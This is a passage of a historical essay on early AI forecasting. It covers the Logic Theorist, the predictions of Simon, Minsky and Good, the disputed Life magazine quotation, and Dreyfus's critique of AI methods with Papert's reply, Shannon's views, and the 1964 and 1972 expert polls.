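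In the main experiment, the three researchers gave the program the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 of *Principia*, in order. It could use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and most of the others took one to five minutes, though a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, its three inventors named the program as one of the authors of a brief paper, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* turned down.

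History of Information also credits the program with proving theorems as well as a talented mathematician could. Its inventors claimed less in 1958, when they compared the difficulty of the problems to that of high-school geometry. Their other experiments showed how much the program depended on having the right theorem in memory. With all the earlier theorems in memory, it proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. It failed when given only the axioms, but with the axioms and theorem 2.03 it succeeded in three steps and fifteen minutes.

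Newell, Shaw and Simon saw a resemblance to people here, since a person who is stuck may also succeed after a hint. But they reported that the time needed rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each further step in a proof. Extra knowledge could even slow the program down. It took 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems, which led it into many attempts that failed, but only 15 minutes when it had just the axioms and one earlier theorem. The paper thus gave readers in 1958 good evidence that heuristic search worked and some reason to worry about longer proofs.

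### From logic to thinking in general

The Logic Theorist, a computer program, showed that a mechanism can find proofs. Newell and colleagues argued that the program's elementary steps must therefore be enough for finding them, and that a theory of problem solving needed nothing more. They knew that two systems can do the same thing by different processes, but they replied that nobody had specified any other mechanism for such tasks except exhaustive search.

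This was a strong argument about elementary logic, but to extend it to all thinking, the optimists had to assume that other kinds of thinking were also searches of this sort. Newell, Shaw and Simon expected a person's program for solving mathematical problems to have important similarities to the same person's program for choosing a chess move. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that the first AI researchers generally believed certain great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour, and thought they could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else.

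Newell and Simon soon began to test this assumption. In the summer of 1957 they studied a record of one person thinking aloud while solving logic problems, and drew from it a method they called means-ends analysis. The solver finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, recalls an operation that usually reduces that kind of difference, applies it, and repeats the process. With Shaw, they built this method into a program called the General Problem Solver.

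The program could solve problems in several fields, so its method was more general than the Logic Theorist's. But for each field, someone first had to supply a way to represent the problem, a set of operations, and information about which operations reduced which differences. Its inventors found ways for the program to do a little of this work itself, by building operations from simpler ones and learning what they were good for. No one yet knew whether a computer could do the rest for an unfamiliar problem.

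Simon later attributed much of the Logic Theorist's influence to the fact that it ran. Others had proposed similar ideas, and Turing and Shannon had both described strategies for computer chess without programming them. Simon called a working program "the moment of truth" and thought it persuaded people in a way that discussion could not.

### Simon and Newell's predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk was joint work with Newell and was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Their listeners applied mathematics to problems such as production scheduling, which can be stated in numbers and solved by known methods. Simon told them that most of the important decisions executives make are different. No formula can produce the wording of a sick-leave policy,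 for example. He said that researchers were now learning how people solve such problems and how to program computers to solve them too.

The blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts from the talk, including four predictions. Within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
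- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years late. None of the four predictions is a forecast of AGI, since a machine could be chess champion and useless at everything else. The general forecast comes just after the list and has no firm date. Simon said that in "a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser is unsure what Simon meant, but thinks that, alongside the ten-year predictions, it suggests highly general AI within a few decades, which seems a fair reading.

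The boldest statements in the talk are about 1957. Simon announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and said that any large, fast computer could be programmed to show intuition and insight. He acknowledged that these were very strong assertions, that he could not give the detailed evidence in the talk, and that successful programs were "still very few". Apart from the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell two letters apart and one that designed small electric motors. He also listed a computer that played a fair game of draughts, several others that played rudimentary chess, and one that composed music, which a competent judge had told him was aesthetically interesting.

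Anyone who accepted that machines already created things could reasonably think that important theorems and good music were only ten years away. But Simon used "create" both for finding a three-step proof in elementary logic and for proving an important new theorem, and the Logic Theorist's results gave little idea of how much these differed.

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, objected to the predictions almost at once in a letter to the journal that had printed the talk. His *Letter to the Editor* (Bellman, 1958) advised anyone who wanted honour as a prophet to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. In their reply, also titled *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) took him to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered each charge in turn.

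### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which he wrote for an anniversary volume for his business school after its editors set him the question. Quoted alone, the forecast looks like a prediction of both AGI and robots by 1980.

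In the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser reproduces, Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what employers would use them for. He thought the division of labour would follow comparative advantage. Langlois (2002) explains this economic principle in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* with the example of an office. One person may be better than another at both management and secretarial work, but if their lead is greater in management, it can still be more efficient to give the other person all the secretarial work. In the same way, a company might leave some jobs to people even if a machine could do all of them.

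Simon expected that in 1980 people would still do jobs that require adapting to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. They would also still provide face-to-face services and do some kinds of problem solving with no set procedure. He expected them to do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear whether Simon was forecasting human-level AI. Langlois contrasts the essay with Simon's better-known predictions about AI research and finds that the essay's account of how people and machines would divide the work holds up remarkably well.

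The passage shows that Simon did not expect machines to have taken over all work by 1980. It does less to soften his forecast of what they would be able to do. Comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, so Simon could consistently predict that people would keep some jobs and that machines would be able to do all of them. He introduced his twenty-year claim with the word "technologically", and he does not retract it in the passage. The most natural reading is that he expected very capable machines by 1980 and thought that it would often be cheaper to employ a person.

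### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In a 1961 statement that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of work on machines that solve intellectual problems, and wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He believed that Simon and his colleagues agreed. He gave no date and said only that machines "may" surpass us. Minsky was 33 and lived until 2016, so his forecast left room for half a century of work.

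By 1967 he was much more definite. He pointed to machines that learned to play games, worked on abstract mathematical problems and dealt with ordinary language, and called them the beginnings of a technological revolution. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that means the 1990s. "Few" and "substantially" qualify the forecast slightly, but its context doesn't change its meaning, as the context of Simon's sentence arguably does. This forecast is the clearest evidence that a leading researcher expected something close to AGI within a generation.

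McCarthy may have expected it even sooner. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Moravec was writing 25 years later, so his account is weaker evidence than anything McCarthy wrote at the time. In the 1970s McCarthy himself gave a range of five to 500 years.

### Good's explosion and its changing date

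I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, went further than Simon or Minsky by asking what would happen after thinking machines arrived. In a June 1959 lecture at IBM's research centre in New York State, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which people handed all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer needed to work. Good thought this might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

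Good gave the argument its best-known form in a later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which Muehlhauser dates to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself.

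Parts of this idea were already circulating. The Dartmouth proposal lists self-improvement as something a truly intelligent machine would probably do. In 1952 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a machine that could assemble copies of itself and, because it could learn, make others better adapted to their environment. The passage is in *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion*.

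Good's definition makes it hard to deny that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement would also have to make the next one come at least as quickly. If each gain were harder to achieve than the last, or needed a much more expensive machine, progress could slow even with machines doing the design. The argument also doesn't help to date the first ultraintelligent machine, since the feedback begins only once that machine exists.

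For a date, Good relied on guesses, which he labelled as guesses and changed several times. Muehlhauser collected four.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half: about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that could design a far better one, and explosive progress in science | 1978 |
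| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good's 1959 guess applied only if someone built such a brain within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on" but not certain. Few forecasters of the period were so explicit about their uncertainty. Between 1959 and 1970 his central estimate moved back fifteen years, from about 1979 to 1994. Some of this shift may be due to the change of target from a useful artificial brain to a machine that far surpasses every human being, which is harder to build.

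In 1962 he supported his date, and a guess at the cost, with an argument from evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He therefore thought the main problem was to match a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. The argument assumes that the longer a task took evolution, the harder it will be for engineers. Even if that is right, it only shows which part of the work will take longest, so 1978 remained a guess.

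Good thought that heuristic search alone would not produce an ultraintelligent machine, and that designing one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. In his paper of more than fifty pages, the section on how groups of nerve cells might work together takes up twenty, and the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four. The paper grew out of talks Good gave from October 1962 onwards. Its opening sentence is as bold as anything Simon wrote: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

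### Did Minsky promise human-level AI in three to eight years?

The forecast with the shortest timescale in this period was attributed to Minsky, who may never have made it. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that "from three to eight years" would bring "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

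Darrach claimed to have heard this himself and to have checked it with other researchers. He wrote that many of them thought the timetable somewhat wishful and commonly asked for 15 years. It isn't absurd to think Minsky said something of the kind, since he had been publicly optimistic in 1967 and the second half of the quotation closely resembles Good's argument, which was already in print.

The evidence against the quotation is stronger. According to two histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied making the statement when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, recalled that many quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, although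 the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never showed him a demonstration.

Other errors in the article can be confirmed without relying on anyone's memory. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey, with the right equipment and instructions, could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth. At the time, the robot could barely get along a straight corridor.

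Minsky's denial is more reliable than his later account of what he had believed. He issued the denial as soon as the article appeared, and it fits his published 1967 forecast of success within a generation better than the quotation does, since three to eight years from 1970 would have meant 1978 at the latest. In the 1997 interview he recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it dates from 1981. The quotation should not count as one of Minsky's forecasts. The "15 years" should not count as a view widely held among his colleagues either, because the only source for it is the same article.

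### How much of the hype is in the originals

Muehlhauser, who read many of these forecasts in context, concluded that hype about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. The original texts mostly support his conclusion. The Dartmouth proposal promised progress on parts of the problem and gave no date for solving it. Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions were about four specific achievements. The *Life* quotation is probably false, at least as Darrach printed it.

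Minsky's 1967 forecast and Good's of 1962, however, hold up when read in context. So does Simon's 1960 claim about what machines would be able to do, although the same essay contradicts the usual picture of a world without human workers. Anyone who took all three at their word would have expected machines to do most of what people do by some time between 1978 and the end of the century. The originals therefore don't support the most extreme dates, but they do show a real expectation of something like AGI within a generation.

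It is harder to know how many researchers shared that expectation. In most early publications on AI, researchers did not say how fast they expected the field to move, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it than Simon and Minsky did. The earliest survey he found is from 1972. In it, 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years.

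## The critics of method and the forecasters of a long wait

Nearly three-quarters of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected to wait more than twenty years for a machine with adult human intelligence. People in and around the field had expected a long wait or criticized its methods since its first years. Most gave no date, so later writers had less to quote. The best known, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, also gave no date but attacked the field's methods at length.

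### Four areas of research in 1965

Dreyfus taught at MIT. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, as a consultant to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and the resulting paper is dated December 1965.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) criticized earlier philosophers on both sides. Some assumed that engineers would build robots indistinguishable from people and asked whether such robots would really think. Others declared that no machine could love or make a moral choice. He thought both groups had believed the field's publicity. He asked the more modest question of how far anyone could program a digital computer to do simple things that children do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognizing patterns.

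He compared claims with results in four areas and found early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. In game playing, Arthur Samuel's draughts program had beaten a former champion of Connecticut, but chess programs had advanced in nine years only from a six-by-six board to a full one, and they still played badly. In problem solving, Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the difficulties in organizing programs such as the General Problem Solver were still at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not doing so in 1963.

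Dreyfus's best evidence came from machine translation. Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and many people concluded that good automatic translation was close. Over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, and researchers learned mainly how complicated grammar and meaning are. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on the problem, said that researchers had been confident early on because they solved many problems quickly and did not realize that these were the simplest ones and that the "few" that remained were very hard. By 1963 Oettinger himself called the outlook grim.

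Pattern recognition fits the scheme less well because, as Dreyfus admitted, it never had an easy early success. Its forecasts did recede, however. In 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates put a reliable print reader five years away. In 1963 Oettinger thought that for the foreseeable future such machines would handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typing.

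Two leading researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon, even though he would never get there by climbing. Later writers called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy.

### What people did and programs did not

Stalled research might only have needed more time, so Dreyfus tried to show that something was wrong with the approach by identifying what people do in these areas that programs did not. He took much of his evidence from Newell and Simon's own comparisons of people thinking aloud with the steps of their programs.

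Dreyfus called the first ability fringe consciousness, an awareness at the margin of attention. In one of the records, a chess player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended before he works through any moves and replies. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a player considers fewer than a hundred positions when analysing a move, so he could hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board made that area look interesting, without the player considering them one by one. A researcher could answer that the player had searched unconsciously, but Dreyfus asked why, if unconscious search is fast and accurate, the player would stop it at the rook and go on searching slowly and consciously.

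The second ability was telling the essential from the incidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems. They called eight of its twelve operations essential because these changed an expression a great deal, such as by reducing "P or P" to "P". The other four made small changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored small differences, then used that solution as a plan for the original. Dreyfus pointed out that the three men had sorted the operations themselves before the program ran. The insight into the problem was theirs, and nobody had suggested how a machine might do the sorting.

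Understanding language required a third ability, tolerance of ambiguity. Bar-Hillel had given the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. Any reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, a fact that neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains. Dreyfus added that people often leave a meaning vague and make it only as precise as they need. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd and "stand one mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

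He thought that recognizing patterns required all three abilities. People recognize an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles one they think typical, even though they may be unable to name a feature that all Cézannes share. He drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had compared the things we call by one name to the members of a family. Each resembles some of the others, but they need not all share any one trait.

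Dreyfus argued that researchers remained confident because they assumed that human thinking, like a computer's processing, must consist of small, definite steps that somebody would eventually find. The only evidence he found for this assumption was the programs themselves, and researchers excused the programs' failures by appealing to the same assumption. Newell and Simon had claimed to explain one person's behaviour completely, "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". Dreyfus asked what people would have thought of Galileo if he had announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

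Unlike Lucas or Jefferson, Dreyfus also conceded that a digital computer could in principle produce whatever behaviour the brain produces. He believed that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, so a computer could reproduce its behaviour by solving the equations that describe it. He thought this was useless in practice, since nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. Even a successful simulation would not show that people think in discrete steps. A chemical solution settles into equilibrium without calculating anything, even though a computer would have to calculate a great deal to predict the result.

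### Where Dreyfus put the boundary

In the last part of the paper, Dreyfus argued that the obstacles were more than temporary. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance, but occasionally the result depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A machine that examined every such fact would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Unless a programmer stepped in, a program that had to work out which facts and operations were essential would need a second program to guide it, then a third to guide the second. To define a word such as "danger" in chess completely, the programmer would have to consider more and more of the position, including features that themselves depend on which pieces are in danger.

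He then sorted intelligent activities into four kinds.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association, where meaning does not matter | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, draughts, elementary logic, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess, go, harder mathematics, finding complex patterns in noise | Small |
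| Informal tasks | Ordinary language, riddles, ill-defined problems, recognizing varied or distorted patterns | None |

On this view, researchers had succeeded with the first two kinds and wrongly expected the same methods to work for the others. The paper is less clear about how soon they would reach the limit. About three-quarters of the way through, Dreyfus wrote that only experiments could show how much further faster machines and better programs would go, but that recent failures "suggest the boundary may be near". Twenty pages later he wrote that these failures suggest "the boundary is near", and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". In the pages between, he argued that a boundary exists but gave no new evidence of how near it was.

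For the short run, he recommended that people and computers work together. In chess, for example, a person would choose the interesting part of the board and a machine would calculate the variations. He thought machines that could handle informal tasks would have to be "non-digital automata", and the only existing prototype was the human brain. The alchemists of his title had some early success with quicksilver and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He noted that people did eventually turn lead into gold, but only after they had given up alchemy for chemistry and then nuclear physics.

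### A reply from MIT

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote the most detailed answer to Dreyfus. His memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), was at least as rude as the paper it answered. Papert said that Dreyfus almost always got his facts wrong and classed as impossible some programs that a beginner could write. The memo is marked as a draft and not for distribution.

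Papert denied that AI research had stagnated. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early papers, and someone who reads only the first papers in a field will find early success and then nothing. The field had since moved on, and a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT had beaten Dreyfus himself. Papert also thought that outsiders mistook maturity for failure. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later specialists worked on metals or equations and could not have flown one. AI researchers were likewise turning from complete demonstrations to technical problems, which look like less progress to anyone who judges each project by how intelligent its machine seems.

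Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus never considered whether programs had failed because the task was too big for the computer, in which case a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. Dreyfus also tended to take the failure of one procedure as proof that none would work. For instance, he worried about how long a computer would need to search an enormous list, as though the only way to find a number in a telephone directory were to read from the first page.

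Dreyfus had also written that a draughts program could explore every possibility "to a depth of as many as twenty moves", which he used to explain why draughts was easier than chess. Papert calculated that with only five legal moves at each turn, twenty moves produce about 95 trillion sequences. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move. Draughts programs therefore couldn't examine every possibility either, and draughts differed from chess only in degree.

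Papert answered the racing example by observing that people overlook relevant facts too. Every intelligent person, like the machine, sometimes does worse than an intelligent person would. He also argued that how chess feels to a player does not show how a machine must play it, and shows little about how the player's brain does it. This weakens the argument from the undefended rook, which shows only that the player was unaware of a search, not that none took place.

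Papert proposed four barriers that might stand between researchers and a mildly intelligent robot: the task might be impossible for any finite machine, or it might require a better theory, more money, or more people with the right talents. He thought that intelligence depends on a great deal of knowledge, so money and people mattered most. He also thought Dreyfus was drawing large conclusions from experiments that had taken less work than creating a new programming language.

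The list is more useful than a yes or no, but Papert probably underestimated the need for theory. His examples of what money might buy were a hundred years of one programmer's work and a memory of a billion bits, about 125 megabytes. Personal computers had that much memory by around 2000, but nobody had used them to build a generally intelligent robot. Papert had good grounds for saying that Dreyfus had not proved the methods hopeless, but did not show that they would work on a larger scale.

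### Dreyfus's record

Later writers disagree about this quarrel. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus was badly misinformed and that researchers were right to ignore him. Daniel Crevier's history gave him nearly the opposite impression, that Dreyfus was correct on many counts, though he overstated some points and took an unhelpful tone. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work "very prescient" and think it could have improved AI research if it had been less antagonistic. They find it striking that an outsider did so much better than the Dartmouth group, who by any reasonable measure should have been the more reliable forecasters.

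Muehlhauser expected to side with McCorduck, because he had little hope for a critique by a philosopher whose dissertation was on Heidegger. After reading the 1965 paper, he judged it largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and that those who did often misrepresented it. He added that he couldn't know what he would have thought of it in 1965, without fifty years of hindsight.

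The record supports Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of the time. Machine translation lost its American government funding within a year of his paper. Crevier, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s were of little use outside carefully simplified problems, which is close to what Dreyfus had said. Dreyfus was also right that progress in the other areas would depend on recognizing patterns. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Wollowski (2024) points out that the go program AlphaGo Zero uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions and that large language models look for patterns in sentences.

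But these programs run on digital computers. They are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Wollowski judged in 2024 that they outperformed people in three of the four areas. The exception was problem solving, where they have since improved a good deal. Dreyfus thought a digital computer could try to match people at informal tasks only by following explicit rules, which he expected to fail, or by simulating the chemistry of the brain, which he expected to take too long. Neural networks do neither. Perhaps he could not have been expected to foresee how well they would work, but his remarks about typical examples and family resemblance describe fairly well what they are good at.

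Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus's "digital computer" as a computer programmed with the techniques of the time, which would excuse the error. Parts of the paper allow this reading, but it is generous. Dreyfus wrote that the machines he had in mind "could not be digital computers", and he endorsed what he took to be Shannon's view, that a digital computer cannot cope with ambiguity because it is by nature a discrete machine. He was right about the programs of the time, but wrong about the hardware and wrong to think that the limit was near for every program a digital computer might run.

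### Shannon, Pierce, Licklider and Turing on the wait

Shannon's views were more mixed than Dreyfus's use of him suggests. In remarks at MIT in 1961, which Muehlhauser reproduces, he listed differences between computers and brains. One wrong connection usually makes a computer malfunction, but the brain keeps working with many faulty parts, and its wiring looks rather random, at least locally. A computer does one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's cells are active at once. Shannon suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. He thought people might find it very difficult to invent one, but that if they did, the parts to build it would probably be ready within a decade.

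Two years later Shannon compared AI to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected few spectacular results from simulated nerve cells in the next decade or two, because the largest simulations had a few thousand cells and he estimated that the brain had ten billion. But he also wrote that heuristic programming, the method Dreyfus thought exhausted, was in its infancy and would make remarkable advances in ten or twenty years. Muehlhauser quotes his warning that prophecies about technology are usually too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line. Shannon doubted that existing computers would lead to general intelligence, but he didn't say when anything better would arrive.

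At a 1961 discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked Minsky how long he would have to wait to collect on his bets. Bell Labs had to decide what to fund at the time, so an answer of "eventually" was of little use. According to Shannon, Pierce had also said that computers do long numerical calculations easily but have unusual difficulty recognizing patterns and exercising judgment. Pierce later chaired the committee whose 1966 report ended government support for machine translation. Dreyfus names him, with Bar-Hillel and Oettinger, among those who wanted to build systems in which people and computers worked together.

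Licklider had made the fullest case for such a partnership in 1960. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work that prepares for an insight or a decision. He could be vague about how long the partnership would last, because the work was worth doing whether that was ten years or 500. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, he expected those years to be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind".

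Turing belongs here too, though his published forecast usually puts him among the optimists. *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952) was a discussion broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme that January, with Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite as the other speakers. In the transcript that Copeland prints in *The Essential Turing*, Newman supposes that it will be a long time before a machine stands any chance in the test if the questioners may ask whatever they like. Turing agrees and says that it will take at least a hundred years, which makes 2052 his earliest date for passing an unrestricted test, the closest he came to describing AGI. His 1950 forecast for the end of the century is consistent with this, because it concerned five minutes of questioning and only partial success.

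### Two polls

Individual statements can't show how common any of these views was, and only two polls from the period help. The first was part of a general study of the future, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. They ran four rounds, with separate panels on subjects that included space, weapons and automation. One question was when a machine would be able to understand standard intelligence tests and score above 150, and the median answer was about 1990.

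This forecast was less bold than Minsky's, even though few people score 150, because the item required only that the machine answer printed questions. A machine could do that and still be unable to run an office or hold a conversation. The panel's members were also not mainly AI researchers. Their answer shows that well-informed people in 1964 found a fairly short forecast for one impressive achievement reasonable, but not that they expected AGI by 1990.

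The 1972 poll had the more relevant question and respondents better placed to answer it. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked the 67 computer scientists when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as follows.

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
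| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The median respondent expected the machine between 1992 and 2022, but the largest group chose the longest wait available, and that group was right. The respondents apparently didn't say how confident they were, so a person who was sure of 2000 counts the same as one who was guessing. The poll also came after the disappointments of the late 1960s. The same people weren't polled in 1962, when they might well have given earlier dates.

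### Why the published dates overstate the optimism

The published forecasts make the profession look much bolder than this. One likely reason, which Muehlhauser suggested, is that sceptics had less cause to write about the question. Bar-Hillel and Oettinger published their doubts, but about translation, the subject they knew, so a search for AGI forecasts would miss them.

Very few forecasts survive, too. Of the 65 published forecasts in a collection that other researchers had assembled, Muehlhauser classed only five as early, meaning that the first AI scientists made them before 1971. The average of those five is little evidence of what everyone else expected. Journalists also chose which views to report. Darrach's article in *Life* did report that many computer scientists dismissed talk of machine autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla", but people remembered the forecast of three to eight years.

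Even critics could be misled about how optimistic the field was. Dreyfus described its researchers as "unqualifiedly optimistic" and thought that only Shannon understood how large the problem was, but he had taken the field's opinion largely from what its most confident members had published.

This selection does not explain all of the optimism. In 1972, even after the setbacks, more than a quarter of Michie's respondents still expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years. The leaders of the main American laboratories, Minsky at MIT, McCarthy at Stanford, and Newell and Simon at Carnegie, were also among the boldest forecasters. They were the people reporters and government agencies were most likely to ask.

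## Whether success at chess and theorem proving showed that general intelligence was near

When the boldest forecasters gave reasons for their dates, they mostly pointed to programs that played board games or proved theorems. Critics of AI's methods accepted many of these results, and Dreyfus called the first work on games perhaps the most impressive in the field. But they disputed how much further the same kind of work would lead.

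### Why researchers chose chess

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, conceded that a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would act as "a wedge" in attacking more significant problems. He listed eight other kinds of machine he thought possible in the immediate future, including machines that would translate languages, make logical deductions and orchestrate a melody. Chess was a convenient start because its rules and goal are exact, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. People also generally believed that playing it well required thought, so a good chess program would force them either to admit that a machine could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

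Some of the first AI researchers hoped to find in chess the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. They seem to have reasoned that a chess master cannot examine every possibility, so he must have an efficient way of finding the few that matter. An executive or a mathematician has the same difficulty. On this view, if people use one method for all these tasks, a program that plays like a master must contain that method, and researchers would only have to give the program different facts for other tasks.

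This reasoning has two weak points. First, people may not use one method for everything. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, remarked with hindsight that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Second, a machine might play well by a method that people do not use and that works only for chess.

Newell, Shaw and Simon nevertheless argued that their first successes would lead to much larger ones. In a 1958 passage that Dreyfus quotes, they repeated the forecasts that a computer would prove an important theorem and write good music. Their experience with logic and chess had persuaded them that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs.

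Dreyfus later credited Bar-Hillel with naming this inference the "first-step fallacy". People who make it assume that an early success is the first part of a continuous path, as if the man in the tree only had to keep climbing to reach the moon. But some first steps do lead where people hope. The Wright brothers' first flight covered 120 feet, and later aeroplanes crossed oceans on the same principles. The inference is a fallacy when it rests on the early success alone. A forecaster also needs to know something about the remaining steps, and in chess anyone could calculate part of this.

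### How the possibilities multiply

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. Each allows about 35 replies, so one move by each side can go 1,225 ways. Programmers call a move by one player a half-move. Four half-moves give about 1.5 million possible lines of play, and eight give about 2 trillion. This rapid growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A computer that examined a million lines a second would take a second and a half to search four half-moves ahead and 26 days to search eight. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two half-moves further in the same time.

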